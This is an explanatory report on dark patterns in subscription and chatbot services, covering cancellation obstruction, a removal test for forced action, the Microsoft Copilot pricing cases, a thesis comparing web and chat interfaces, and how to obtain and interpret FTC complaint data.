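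The company can't always remove the second billing system, but it can tell customers which system bills them, for example with an account page that names the app store and links to the right setting. The design is harder to defend if the company has a record that the store takes the payment but the page only suggests contacting support. A tester should map each route separately, because cancelling may be easy on the web and hard in the app, or the reverse.

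The map should continue past the confirmation, since a company may keep charging after it. The FTC alleged that Chegg, an online study service, charged nearly 200,000 customers after they had asked to cancel, according to the law firm Olshan's *FTC Reaches $2.5 Billion Settlement With Amazon Over Automatically Renewing Prime Memberships*. Chegg paid $7.5 million to settle and agreed to provide a simple way to cancel. When testing a chatbot, the tester should keep the payment card active through at least one more billing date, because cancelling the card would hide any further attempt to charge it.

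A user who deletes their account can lose more than the chatbot. Joshi and colleagues point out that Meta AI can train on information from a person's Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook accounts, and that people can do little to opt out short of deleting all of those accounts. Someone who only wants to opt out of the training would then lose contact with friends. CDT describes its "Difficult to Delete" pattern as something platforms could do, so each chatbot still has to be tested for it.

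Saved work is a different kind of barrier to cancelling, and probably a bigger one for chatbots than for delivery services. CDT cites a researcher who lost two years of work when he turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and the system deleted his whole history. He was changing a privacy setting, not cancelling, but people who fear a similar loss if they cancel have a reason to keep paying. CDT classes the case as coercion, which is debatable on this evidence because the deletion itself earned the company nothing and some people want their stored data erased when they withdraw consent. If the system gave no warning, that would be a serious usability fault. It would become a dark pattern if the company used the threat of deletion to keep people sharing data or paying.

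Before cancelling, a tester should add a few conversations, files and saved instructions to the account, export them, and check that the export opens and is complete. After cancelling, she should check what remains on the free plan and for how long. CDT recommends that companies give users accessible controls for exporting and deleting their data. Even when a companion app's export works, a file of old messages doesn't reproduce the character the user was talking to.

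### When a chatbot guards the exit

A company can also make customers go through a chatbot to cancel some other service, such as a bank account or a phone contract. The chatbot may send the customer to a help page instead of handling the request, repeat a question the customer has already answered, or offer no way to reach a person. Because the obstruction occurs in the chatbot's replies, a map of the flow has to include the exact wording of both sides of the conversation.

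The main official study, *Chatbots in consumer finance* by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), is now mostly of historical interest. When it was published in June 2023, much of the industry still relied on simple systems that followed menus or keywords, and banks were only starting to adopt language models. All ten of the largest US commercial banks already had a chatbot, and an estimated 37% of the US population had used one in 2022.

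The bureau described "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps giving unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a human. In July 2022, a customer whose credit card payment was due that day complained that the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles, and said they expected a late fee. Another person was disputing a debt with a company where they had no account, but its chat kept directing them to log in.

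The CFPB quoted eight complaints, dated between June 2020 and January 2023, and linked each to its entry in the bureau's public database. It said such complaints were increasing but gave no count, and it did not explain how it chose these eight. The complaints are good evidence that people got stuck, but not of how often. None of them is about cancelling a service or closing an account. The study therefore supports the claim that chatbots kept customers from reaching a person, but only suggests that they could keep customers from leaving in the same way.

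At least two of the eight look like technical faults. One bank's app kept asking which account the customer meant, and another chatbot froze on its typing screen. The CFPB also suggested that some companies might choose automation deliberately to raise revenue, since automated systems may be less likely to waive fees. It cited a news story about rent-setting software, which is weak evidence about banks. The bureau had better evidence that companies use chatbots to cut costs, citing an industry estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per customer interaction. A company can therefore gain from a chatbot that keeps people away from staff, even if nobody designed it to trap them.

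Since then, much of the regulatory activity has moved to states and cities. The consumer advocate Elliott (August 2026) reported in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that US states were passing laws to guarantee access to a real person, and criticised the federal government for leaving some consumers in chat loops. New York City has proposed customer service rules that cover automated systems. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, writes in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* that the city wants to treat automated service that responds without helping customers as deception. He also remarks that a customer who disappears looks like a success. If a company counts every chat that ends without a human as a solved problem, each abandoned cancellation improves its figures.

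Testers should phrase the same request in several ways, such as "cancel my plan", "stop charging me" and "close my account". The CFPB warned that some chatbots recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words. Similarly, the FTC alleged that typing "cancel prime" and "how to cancel Prime" into Amazon's search bar led to different pages. On the map, testers should record how many clear requests the customer made before the chatbot acted on one, how many times they asked for a person, and how long they waited for that person to reply. They should also record whether the person could cancel the service or only sent the customer back to the chatbot.

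### Offers to stay, identity checks and faults

Companies defend some of these steps, often with good reason. A customer who is leaving because of the price may welcome a discount, and someone about to lose saved conversations needs to know. The District Court's order against Amazon doesn't ban offers to stay. It defines a "Save Offer" to include any reason for keeping the membership, and the only limit on how many Amazon may show is the general requirement that cancelling be simple.

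Identity checks protect customers from strangers who get into their accounts. The checks should be stricter when a stranger could do more harm. Deleting an account may destroy years of conversations, so asking for the password again is sensible. A demanding check is harder to justify for cancelling a subscription, because the customer can usually undo the cancellation by subscribing again.

The combination of steps matters more than any one of them. Researchers built an obstructive cancellation process for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of how people and AI agents cope with manipulative interfaces. The process combined several confirmation screens, a required reason and a password. A fair cancellation process might include any one of these. There is no agreed number of steps at which a process becomes obstructive, but the following criteria are a workable start.

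| Part of the exit | Usually legitimate | Obstruction | Innocent cause to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer to stay | One offer, as easy to decline as to accept | The offer returns after a refusal, or clicking on it abandons the cancellation without warning | The chatbot and the website don't share a record of the refusal |
| Identity check | The check the company uses for signing in or changing a card | The company demands more proof to leave than it did to buy | A recent fraud alert on the account |
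| Question about reasons | The user can skip it | Cancellation stops without an answer, or each answer brings another offer | A wrongly configured form |
| Change of channel | The customer must go to the store that takes the payment | The company takes the payment but makes web customers phone or write | Two billing systems |
| Misunderstood request | The chatbot asks once for other wording, then gives a link or a person | It repeats the question after a clear request and offers no other route | A fault, or a short list of keywords |

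By these criteria, Pallo's half-price offer was acceptable the first time and obstructive when it appeared again at step 9. The sign-in code was fine. The missing cancel button in the billing settings is the most serious problem, because the company took the payment through its website and could have let users cancel there too.

Testers often can't tell from a single trace whether a chatbot is obstructing cancellation or malfunctioning. To check, they can ask the same chatbot for something the company wants to sell, such as an upgrade. If that fails too, a general fault is likely. If the chatbot completes the upgrade in one message but sends every cancellation to email, the difference needs explaining, although there could be an honest reason, such as a refund that staff have to calculate. Trying again on another device and another day helps rule out a temporary failure. If cancellation still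 fails, the tester should report it to the company and keep a dated copy of the report, because a fault that blocks only cancellations becomes harder to distinguish from a deliberate choice the longer the company knows about it and leaves it in place.

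## Spotting forced action, which conversation can hide

Forced action is easier to miss than a hard-to-find cancel button, because an unnecessary demand can look like part of the service. A familiar example is a shop that won't sell a book until the customer opens an account. A chatbot can make the same kind of demand through a series of polite questions.

### The removal test

A simple way to identify forced action is to imagine the service without the demanded step. If the company could still deliver what the user came for, requiring the step is forced action, unless the company has a good reason for it, such as preventing fraud or obeying the law.

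To apply the test, an investigator writes down the task in the user's own words, lists every demand the user must meet to complete it, and strikes out the demands one at a time. The wording matters because a company can describe a task so that almost any step seems essential. For example, a shop could justify requiring an account by describing the task as joining its loyalty scheme, when the user only wants to buy a charger, which doesn't require one.

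The test excludes openly stated prices. A shop could hand over a charger without taking money, so every price would otherwise count as forced action. The test also excludes anything the user can skip, although a chatbot that keeps making an optional request after the user refuses may be nagging. Testers should try refusing, because a chatbot may accept "I'd rather not say" even when its question sounds compulsory.

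The best evidence is a working version of the service without the step. Balliu (2026) made such versions for an experiment in *GUI vs CUI*, a TU Wien thesis comparing graphical and conversational user interfaces. She built mock-ups of dark patterns, then designed neutral counterparts without the manipulative element. In one mock-up, a customer wants to return a faulty USB-C charger to TechMarket, an invented shop, and the shop's chatbot asks for several things before it deals with the return.

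| The chatbot asks for | Could the return go ahead without it? | Result of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | Probably not, since the shop has to find the order and send instructions | Necessary |
| Phone number | Yes, if the shop has an email address | Forced action, unless the courier needs it |
| Product rating | Yes | Forced action |
| Description of what went wrong | Usually, though it helps the shop confirm the fault | Acceptable if brief |

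Balliu counts five unnecessary requests in this conversation. The removal test gives a lower number, and her own suggested wording for an honest returns chatbot includes a request for the customer's email address.

The same test works when a general assistant asks questions before answering. The right dose of a child's medicine may depend on the child's weight, but not on the family's postcode. Testers can withhold a detail and see whether they still get a useful answer. They should also record how many questions the chatbot asked before answering and whether it said in advance how many there would be.

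### Registration and consent to training

A service needs user accounts to keep saved chats or manage subscriptions. Requiring an account to answer a single question is harder to justify. If a company lets people use its chatbot on the web without an account but requires one in its app, registration isn't technically necessary for the task. The company may still have a reason for the requirement, such as limiting abuse, but it should be able to state that reason.

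Some demands are clearly unnecessary. Balliu cites a complaint about a business chatbot on WhatsApp that made people opt in to "alerts and updates" before they could use any of its services. Other demands have become so common that users find it odd when they are missing, so users' sense of what is normal is a poor guide to what is necessary. Balliu's neutral bookshop let customers check out as guests, and three of the six participants who commented on it raised concerns, one because it felt "too minimal and unusual".

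Consent to training is separate from consent to processing or storage. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, and the company has to store the conversation if the user wants to return to it later. Neither requires training a future model on the conversation, because the reply comes from a model the company has already trained.

A training setting that is on by default but easy to turn off isn't forced action, although the default may be a form of interface interference. It becomes forced action if people can't chat without agreeing, or if they lose a feature that doesn't depend on training, such as saved history, when they refuse. Whether this happened to the researcher in CDT's example who lost his ChatGPT history depends on what the "data consent" option covered. The loss was unnecessary if the option covered only training, but it followed from his choice if the option also covered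 storage.

Meta AI is a stronger candidate for forced action, since opting out of having their data used for training can mean users must delete other Meta accounts. Meta AI doesn't need to train on a user's data to answer a question.

A company could reply that users' data funds its free service, much as Dickinson argues about free apps. Consent to training would then resemble a price, which the test excludes. That defence is reasonable if the company states the exchange as openly as it would state a price, but weak if paying subscribers must also consent to training.

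### Copilot in Microsoft 365

A company can also attach an AI assistant to something people already pay for. The most prominent example is Microsoft's addition of Copilot to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025.

The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* alleges that, from 31 October 2024, Microsoft told home subscribers whose plans renewed automatically that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. The annual price of a Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of a Family plan from A$139 to A$179. It says Microsoft's two emails and a blog post didn't mention the "Classic" plans, which kept the existing features at the old price without Copilot. Subscribers saw that offer only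 if they selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page.

The ACCC says this misled about 2.7 million customers. If all of them had paid the increase for a year, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million in total. The actual figure must be lower, since some people cancelled or found the Classic plans.

The removal test is unusually easy to apply here because Microsoft itself sold the product without the added step. The Classic plans show that Word and Excel work without Copilot and that nobody strictly had to accept it. The ACCC's case is that Microsoft made Copilot look compulsory by hiding the alternative, which is closer to sneaking. Without the Classic plans, customers would have had less choice, but the emails would have described their choices accurately. A coder should therefore record both the bundling and the concealment.

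*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), by the law firm Maddocks, summarises the defence Microsoft has filed. The company accepts that it raised the prices and that the emails and blog post didn't mention the Classic plans. It argues that people who subscribe to software expect it to change, and that Copilot was part of that change. It calls Classic a "retention offer", a temporary plan without further AI updates for people who had started to cancel. It also says the emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a blog post and support article in January 2025 explained the switch to Classic.

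The retention-offer argument has some force, since companies don't normally advertise the discounts they keep for departing customers. But a discount is different from the product the customer already has. Someone who wanted to keep Word at the old price had no reason to start cancelling it. The January post also came months after the first announcement, and people who relied on the emails may never have seen it. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with its main arguments because the messages presented only two choices.

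The ACCC is seeking penalties and redress for consumers under existing consumer law. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. Readers can follow the case using its court file number, NSD1977/2025, which Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung give in their account.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation on 29 July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that the annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 in its Classic version. The authority is examining whether Microsoft made the cheaper plan clear enough to existing customers.

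### The same patterns on a web page and in a chat

Subscribers could see Copilot's price on their bills, but a chatbot's unnecessary questions leave no such trace. Balliu's experiment is useful because it compares how people react to similar demands on a web page and in a chat.

Her 22 participants each viewed 16 shopping scenarios covering obstruction, sneaking, forced action and confirmshaming, which means using guilt or shame to discourage a refusal. Each pattern appeared in a manipulative and a neutral version, both on a web page and in a chat. After each scenario, participants wrote down anything that stood out and rated seven statements about trust, frustration and similar reactions from 1 to 5. Three later gave interviews.

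The table compares the manipulative versions. The effect size, r, measures how consistently people scored the two formats differently, and Balliu treats values above .50 as large. The last column shows how many people gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that the interface felt manipulative. The numbers in brackets give each mock-up's place in the sequence, which was the same for everyone.

| Pattern | Web page | Chatbot | Median trust, web and chat | Effect on trust (r) | Rated manipulative, web and chat |
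| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstruction | Four pages to cancel a streaming service (1st) | Seven turns to cancel a music service (14th) | 3 and 2 | .76 | 13 and 19 of 22 |
| Sneaking | Ticket fees and a pre-ticked protection plan at the final checkout (13th) | Hotel fees and extras revealed after the customer confirms (8th) | 3 and 3 | .69 | 12 and 17 of 22 |
| Confirmshaming | A discount refusal worded "No thanks, I'll pass on the savings" (5th) | A reminder of money saved when the customer turns off recommendations (12th) | 3 and 4 | .19, not significant | 14 and 13 of 22 |
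| Forced action | Compulsory account to buy headphones (9th) | Questions before returning a charger (4th) | 4 and 4 | .39, not significant | 9 and 6 of 22 |

People judged obstruction and sneaking worse in the chat on six of the seven statements. They were also less willing to use those services again. For sneaking, the median trust score was the same in both formats, but most people who scored the two differently trusted the chatbot less. Ratings for confirmshaming were almost the same in both formats, except that people rated the chatbot as slightly more transparent.

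The result for forced action was the opposite. The median comfort score was 3.5 for the chatbot and 2.5 for the web page, with an effect size of .47. This was the only significant difference among the seven comparisons for forced action. Balliu made 28 comparisons across the four patterns, so one or two would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the format made no difference. The comfort result (p = .029) could be one of them.

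The thesis reports that 74% of those who commented noticed the forced action on the web page, against 25% in the chat. The counts are 7 of 11 and 3 of 12, so the first percentage should be 64%. They exclude participants who wrote "nothing", because some may have noticed the demand without describing it. Of the other nine people who commented on the chatbot, five had a vague sense that something was wrong and four saw no problem, including one who called it "very smart and efficient".

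Differences between the mock-ups may explain some of this gap. The web page required a phone number, a date of birth and a password, and it had a pre-ticked newsletter box. The chatbot's requests were more closely related to its task, so participants had less to object to. They may also have been more suspicious by the time they reached the web page, because they had already seen four manipulative mock-ups, including the chatbot from the same invented shop. They had seen only one before the chatbot.

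The fixed order also weakens the result for obstruction, because the web version was the first mock-up participants saw and the chat version was one of the last. Order is less likely to explain the result for sneaking, since participants saw the chatbot before the web page and still judged it more harshly. But the sneaking mock-ups weren't equally bad. The ticket buyer could see the fees before paying, while participants complained that the hotel chatbot had gone ahead without confirmation.

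The experiment has other limits. Participants looked at static mock-ups and never typed a reply or gave away their own data. Balliu recruited mainly through her own contacts and social media, and 15 of the 22 participants were aged 18 to 24. She designed the mock-ups and was the only person to code the comments. The experiment gives a good reason to test whether chat hides forced action, but it doesn't establish that chat does.

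### Why a chat might hide a demand

Balliu offers two main explanations. One, for which she cites work by Nass and Moon, is that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers with human-like cues even though they know they are dealing with a machine. They therefore find it rude when a chatbot stalls a cancellation, and they tend to answer when it asks a civil question.

The other explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant and suitably informative. People therefore assume that a price quoted by a chatbot includes everything important, and that a company needs the phone number its chatbot requests. The hidden fee eventually appears and disproves the first assumption, but nothing in the charger conversation shows that the phone number was unnecessary. This could explain why people noticed sneaking more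 often than forced action in a chat.

Both explanations are plausible, but Balliu's experiment doesn't test them directly. If people respond socially to chatbots, guilt from a chatbot should feel worse than guilt from a button, but it didn't. Balliu suggests that a single guilt-laden message was too mild and that a real chatbot might keep up the pressure. A simpler possibility is that people can see everything a form asks for at once, whereas in a chat they have to remember the earlier questions and guess how many remain.

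Balliu describes better evidence on behaviour from two experiments that Adam and Benlian published in 2024, a field experiment with 386 participants and an online one with 182. The experiments compared ordinary web forms with forms that asked questions one turn at a time, and varied whether the system gave some information before asking for any. In the online experiment, 4% of people gave their email address on the ordinary form, compared with 11% with the chat style alone and 32% when the system also offered information first.

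The eightfold increase therefore combines the effects of two changes, and the chat style alone accounts for only 7 percentage points. If the four groups were about equal in size, 4% was roughly two people and 32% roughly fifteen, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Adam and Benlian also didn't measure whether people saw the requests as manipulative, so their results show that people disclosed more but not whether they noticed the pressure.

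An earlier study by Adam and Klumpe (2019) also found that people were more likely to disclose information both when requests came as a conversation and when the platform first gave information about itself. The conversational style strengthened the second effect.

People don't always tell a chatbot more than they would enter in a form, however. Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis (2024), in *Taking the Chat out of Chatbot*, found that people wrote shorter and lower-quality reviews for a chatbot than on a web form. Comfort with a chatbot also doesn't show that anyone is being manipulated. In a study of health questionnaires, *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms*, 69.9% of participants preferred the chatbot even though it took longer. Some of the comfort Balliu measured may reflect a liking for chat.

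A better experiment would keep the task and the requested information the same, randomise the order, and let people type real answers. One group would see a form, another would get the same questions one at a time, and a third would get them one at a time after the chatbot had listed what it needed and what was optional. If the list makes people more likely to notice and refuse the unnecessary questions, those without it probably missed them because they assumed every question was relevant. If people notice but answer anyway, politeness is a better explanation.

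### Few complaints about demands that people miss

People rarely complain about something they haven't noticed. If equal numbers of people met the chat versions of obstruction and forced action, and everyone who rated one as manipulative complained, obstruction would draw 19 complaints and forced action 6, based on Balliu's figures. The real ratio could be quite different, but few complaints about forced action in chatbots would be weak evidence that it is rare.

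In the Copilot case, the ACCC says that consumer reports and Reddit discussions helped alert it to the hidden choice, and that reports from people who had found the Classic plan while cancelling were especially useful. These people had a higher price to object to and an alternative to point to, but someone who gives a returns chatbot an unnecessary phone number usually has neither.

Asking users directly is of limited help in spotting forced action. After Balliu explained the pattern and showed the charger conversation again, 18 of the 22 participants said that they had already described something related to it or that they could see it now. When she compared these answers with their earlier ratings and excluded the inconsistent ones, only 8 remained, compared with 6 who had rated the chatbot as manipulative before the explanation. A survey that names the pattern first may therefore overstate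 how many people noticed it at the time. Testers will get a more reliable record by applying the removal test to each question in the conversation themselves.

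## Collecting complaints and reading their counts

Complaints are often the first sign an outsider gets of a problem that users notice, such as a subscription that keeps billing them after they tried to cancel. An investigator can collect complaints from several sources, which attract different people and record different details.

| Source | Who files | What a record holds | How to get it | What is missing |
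| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator's file, such as the FTC's | People who want an authority to act | The person's account, the company and the date, often with a state and an age band | A freedom-of-information request | Names, attachments, sometimes part of the text, and any check of the facts |
| Public complaint database, such as the CFPB's | Customers of banks, lenders and similar firms | Product, issue, company and date, sometimes with the customer's account | Search or download it | Most chatbots, because the database covers financial products |
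| App-store reviews | People who use the phone app and choose to rate it | Stars, date and text | Collect them from each country's store | People who use only the website, and billing records |
| Forums | Keen or annoyed users | Posts and replies, sometimes with screenshots | Search the forum | Users who never post, and deleted threads |
| Tip line | People who already suspect a dark pattern | A description, ideally with a screenshot | Ask the organisation that runs it | Ordinary complaints to compare with |
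| The company's support log | Customers who want a fix | The whole exchange, which the company can link to the account and payments | Only the company has it, unless an authority or court demands it | Customers who gave up before reaching support |

In 2021, Consumer Reports and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opened a tip line for the public to submit examples of dark patterns. A tip line is a good way to find new designs, but it can't show what share of a product's complaints concern dark patterns, because it collects no other complaints.

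The CFPB's database, by contrast, takes complaints of every kind but only about financial products, such as the credit cards, mortgages and money transfers that Banking Exchange's *Surprises in CFPB's complaint database* lists. So chatbots appear there mainly when a bank or debt collector runs them.

A company's own complaint log is usually the fullest source. Public Citizen's *New study confirms that few consumers complain to government agencies* describes a study in which victims of most types of fraud complained to the seller or manufacturer more often than to anyone else. The share who did so ranged from 6% of victims of fake computer repairs to 43% of people who paid for something that never arrived. Outsiders seldom see those complaints, so they usually start with the ones filed with regulators.

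### What Consumer Sentinel is for

The FTC gathers complaints for law enforcement agencies in a database called Consumer Sentinel. An FTC spokesperson told the news site FedScoop (*Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*) that the agency doesn't respond to each complaint but uses them to direct its investigations and warn the public about fraud. She did not say whether it was using any of them to investigate an AI company. The FTC subpoenaed two AI companies in October 2026, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to safety incidents, not billing.

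The FTC received 6.5 million reports in 2024, including reports of fraud, identity theft and credit problems. They come from consumers, law enforcement agencies, companies, nonprofits and the Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about businesses. For 2025, Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026) gives a figure of 3 million fraud reports.

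The set of contributors keeps changing. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports nearly 180 data sources, and the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) says the team added 70 in 2025. A company's complaint count can therefore rise because a new contributor has joined.

Nobody has checked these complaints. The FTC's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) & Privacy Act (PA) Handbook* (2025) warns that each one reflects only the experience of the person who made it.

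### Three releases about chatbots

The public can't search Consumer Sentinel, but anyone can ask for copies of complaints under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on access to federal records. Three news organisations have used it to request complaints about chatbots.

In August 2025, Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation* reported on 93 complaints about ChatGPT from the previous year. Some people had trouble cancelling a paid subscription, and others had lost money to fake ChatGPT sites. One person had followed the chatbot's advice on feeding a puppy, which then fell ill. The article prints eight complaints in full, nearly all about delusions or emotional distress. The reporter chose them as the most troubling, so they are not a representative sample of the 93.

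WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, dated between January 2023 and August 2025. The FTC's log of completed requests, *Closed FOIA Requests* (2026), lists WIRED's request, filed on 14 August 2025, for everything mentioning "ChatGPT" or "Chat GPT". Including both spellings is sensible because complainants may use either.

FedScoop requested complaints and received roughly 200 about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others. It published the whole file, so this is the most useful of the three releases for anyone who wants to read more than a journalist's selection.

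Adding the three totals could count the same complaint up to three times, because WIRED's period includes all of Gizmodo's and many of FedScoop's complaints date from the same summer.

No newer batch of complaints to the FTC about chatbots seems to have come out in 2026. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that a lawyer asked the agency in January for records on AI-related harm to children, but does not mention any being released.

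### Gaps in the published file

The file that FedScoop published looks like a spreadsheet column printed on pages too narrow for it. Many long complaints lose the end of every line, and some short ones break off after one line. One person wrote that OpenAI "has made it impossible to cancel a subscription" and that any button must be deeply hidden, but the next sentence stops after its first letter. Another complaint about cancelling ends in the middle of the word after "cancel". A reader can't tell what either person tried, or whether Apple or Google was taking the payment.

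The FTC also deliberately removed material and marked each gap with the legal exemption it relied on. The mark "b(6)", for personal information, replaces names and email addresses, but also links to conversations that people offered as evidence. One complaint about OpenAI now contains little more than "everything in this Thread", followed by the mark.

A longer mark, "b(3):21(f)", replaces some complaints entirely. According to the FTC handbook, the provision it refers to covers complaints from foreign sources that asked for confidentiality and complaints sent through a reporting system that foreign agencies help to run. It also protects material that companies hand over in investigations. Some of the missing complaints may therefore have come from users abroad.

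The redaction isn't perfect. A few people's names remain in the file, and researchers who republish extracts should take them out.

The text has also lost its punctuation, so a scam victim's expected earnings appear as "50100 daily", presumably 50 to 100. Software that extracted amounts of money from it would make some very large errors.

Even if the text were perfect, the number of records wouldn't equal the number of people with a grievance against the product. One person filed an urgent follow-up because the first complaint had produced no confirmation number. Two long complaints about wiped storage drives appear to come from the same user. Another complaint names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, so it could count once or three times. Several concern impostors, including a site with "openai" in its address that offered a fake job reviewing hotels. FedScoop also found that some people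 complaining about xAI had confused it with cryptocurrency services.

### Whether 200 is a limit

Two of the three releases contain about 200 complaints each, and the FTC's FOIA office has stopped at about that number in other cases. In March 2022 the nonprofit Truth in Advertising asked for complaints about Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. The office found 1,291 and offered the newest 200.

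Truth in Advertising (2022) appealed. It argued that the newest 15% of complaints could not show whether complaints were rising or whether their subject had changed, and noted that the FTC had once sent it more than 300 documents. Tucci (2022), the FTC's deputy general counsel, decided the appeal. In her letter, she repeated the office's admission that no regulation sets the limit at 200. The office had relied on court rulings that a request must not be unduly burdensome, but she concluded that 1,291 complaints were not too many and ordered the office to release the rest.

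The practice has continued. *They Are Thieves* (Novak, 2026) reports that the FTC released 200 complaints about the telehealth company Hims & Hers and told Gizmodo that it held more than 4,800 from the past five years. Gizmodo may have asked for a sample and a total. In five other requests in the FTC log, all from July and August 2025, Novak asked for the most recent complaints if there were more than 200, and for the total number.

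Gizmodo received 93 complaints, well below the limit, so the FTC probably sent everything its search found. WIRED received exactly 200, so the limit may have excluded some. If the FTC sent the newest 200, few can be missing, because the oldest of them dates from January 2023 and ChatGPT opened to the public only on 30 November 2022. More could be missing if the office chose them in some other way.

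FedScoop's file is the most likely to be incomplete. It covers several companies, and most of the OpenAI complaints at the start of the file are dated July or August 2025. This could be because the release included only the newest complaints or because complaints really surged. OpenAI withdrew several older models in August, which could have caused a surge.

A better request could settle such questions.

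1. Ask how many complaints the search found, for each company separately, and which search terms the office used.
2. Ask for a spreadsheet, so that the text isn't cut at the edge of a page.
3. List the fields by name. One request in the log asks for the reference number, the date of the complaint, the date of the transaction and the company's standardised name, among others.
4. If the office won't release everything, ask for a spread of complaints instead of the newest. For example, complaints whose reference numbers end in any of four chosen pairs of digits would come to about 192 out of 4,800, from the whole period.
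5. Look in the log for earlier requests on the same subject. Another requester simply quoted three old request numbers and asked for whatever the FTC had released in response. WIRED's is FOIA-2025-02025.

The third item helps because fixed fields are easier to release than free text. In *Ayuda, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, nonprofits sought data from a database that then held about twenty million complaints. The court distinguished fields with a set type of answer from "free-form" fields, in which people can write anything. As Tucci explains, staff have to read free text line by line to remove personal details, and in 2014 the court accepted that doing this for millions of complaints was too much to ask. It is unclear how many complaints, between 1,291 and several million, would be too many.

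Raval (2018) notes in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* that Consumer Sentinel keeps complaints for five years. If that policy still applies, the first complaints about ChatGPT will start to disappear around the beginning of 2028, so researchers should collect them before then.

### Why 93 complaints are not a rate

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo published 93 complaints about it. The ratio of one complaint for every 7.5 million users is close to meaningless as a measure of customer satisfaction.

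The complaint count and the user count cover different groups. The complaints went to a US agency over a year, while the users were worldwide and counted over a single week. Most of those users paid nothing and had no subscription to cancel. To find how often people struggle to cancel, an investigator would need to know how many tried, and only the company has that number.

The larger problem is that few people with a grievance report it to the government. In the study that Public Citizen describes, around 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did.

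Raval, an economist at the FTC, measured this gap for nine companies that had faced legal action by comparing lists of their affected customers with the complaints in Consumer Sentinel. In five of the cases, customers lost about $30 to $110 on average, and there were between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the other four, average losses were about $500 or more, and there were between 28 and 144 complaints per 1,000. Loss size doesn't fully explain the complaint rate, since the case with average losses of about $500 had more complaints per 1,000 victims than two cases with losses in the thousands.

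A chatbot subscription at $20 a month belongs in the cheaper group, because someone who pays for two to five unwanted months loses $40 to $100. If the same complaint rates applied, ten complaints about cancelling could represent about 1,400 to 29,000 people. That range is too wide to be an estimate, but it shows why ten complaints shouldn't reassure anyone. The true number could be even higher, because Raval included only companies with at least 150 complaints and a completed legal case, and companies that attract little attention may have even lower complaint rates.

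### Who complains

The people who complain also differ from those who don't. Raval compared the postal districts of victims with those of complainants. After adjusting for other differences between districts, complaints per victim were 61% lower in a district where all the residents were black than in one where none were. The equivalent difference for Hispanic residents was 43%. These figures describe districts, so they can't show which individuals didn't complain.

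One possible explanation is that people in these areas don't know where to complain. Raval doubts it, because the gap also appeared among victims who had lost thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to find out. Distrust of government doesn't fit well either, since complaints to the private Better Business Bureau showed a similar pattern. He thinks lower trust in society generally is a more likely explanation.

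*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) finds more complaints per resident in heavily black areas. This is compatible with the earlier paper's result if people there are victims much more often. In the earlier paper, Raval corrected for people's reluctance to complain and estimated that the rate of victimisation in heavily black areas was more than three times that in areas with few black residents. The uncorrected complaint rate was only slightly higher in heavily black areas.

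Raval's correction gives more weight to complaints from areas where people tend to complain less. It would be hard to apply to the chatbot complaints. Raval could see postal codes because he worked at the FTC, whereas the complaints Gizmodo printed show at most a state, a month and an age band. States are too big and too mixed for this weighting.

The later paper found that the CFPB receives complaints from a noticeably different mix of communities than other agencies do, so using more than one source covers more people.

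Even the complaint form affects the count. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, found that complaints rose by 28% when the FTC made its website easier to use, mostly because more people who started the form finished it. A chart of complaints about any company would have shown a jump at that point, even if the company's behaviour had not changed.

### Finding an unusual share

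Counts can still show where to look, and the FTC has used them this way. An undated legal article on JD Supra describes the agency's "Surge" and "Top Violator" reports, which list organisations with a suspicious pattern of complaints. It also says that 93.8% of the agency's enforcement actions target a company in the database. This is weak evidence that counts guide enforcement, because almost any company big enough to sue will have attracted some complaints.

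A raw count of complaints mostly identifies big companies. The proportional reporting ratio, which drug regulators use to screen reports of side effects, avoids this by comparing shares of reports instead of totals. A regulator that doesn't know how many people took a medicine can still check whether rashes make up an unusually large share of the reports about it. The same calculation works for complaints about cancelling, as in this invented example.

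| | About cancelling | About anything else | All complaints | Share about cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The product | 30 | 90 | 120 | 25% |
| Comparison products | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |

The ratio is 25% divided by 10%, or 2.5, so cancelling makes up two and a half times as large a share of complaints for this product as for the others. This doesn't mean that its customers are two and a half times as likely to have trouble cancelling, because the calculation doesn't include the number of customers.

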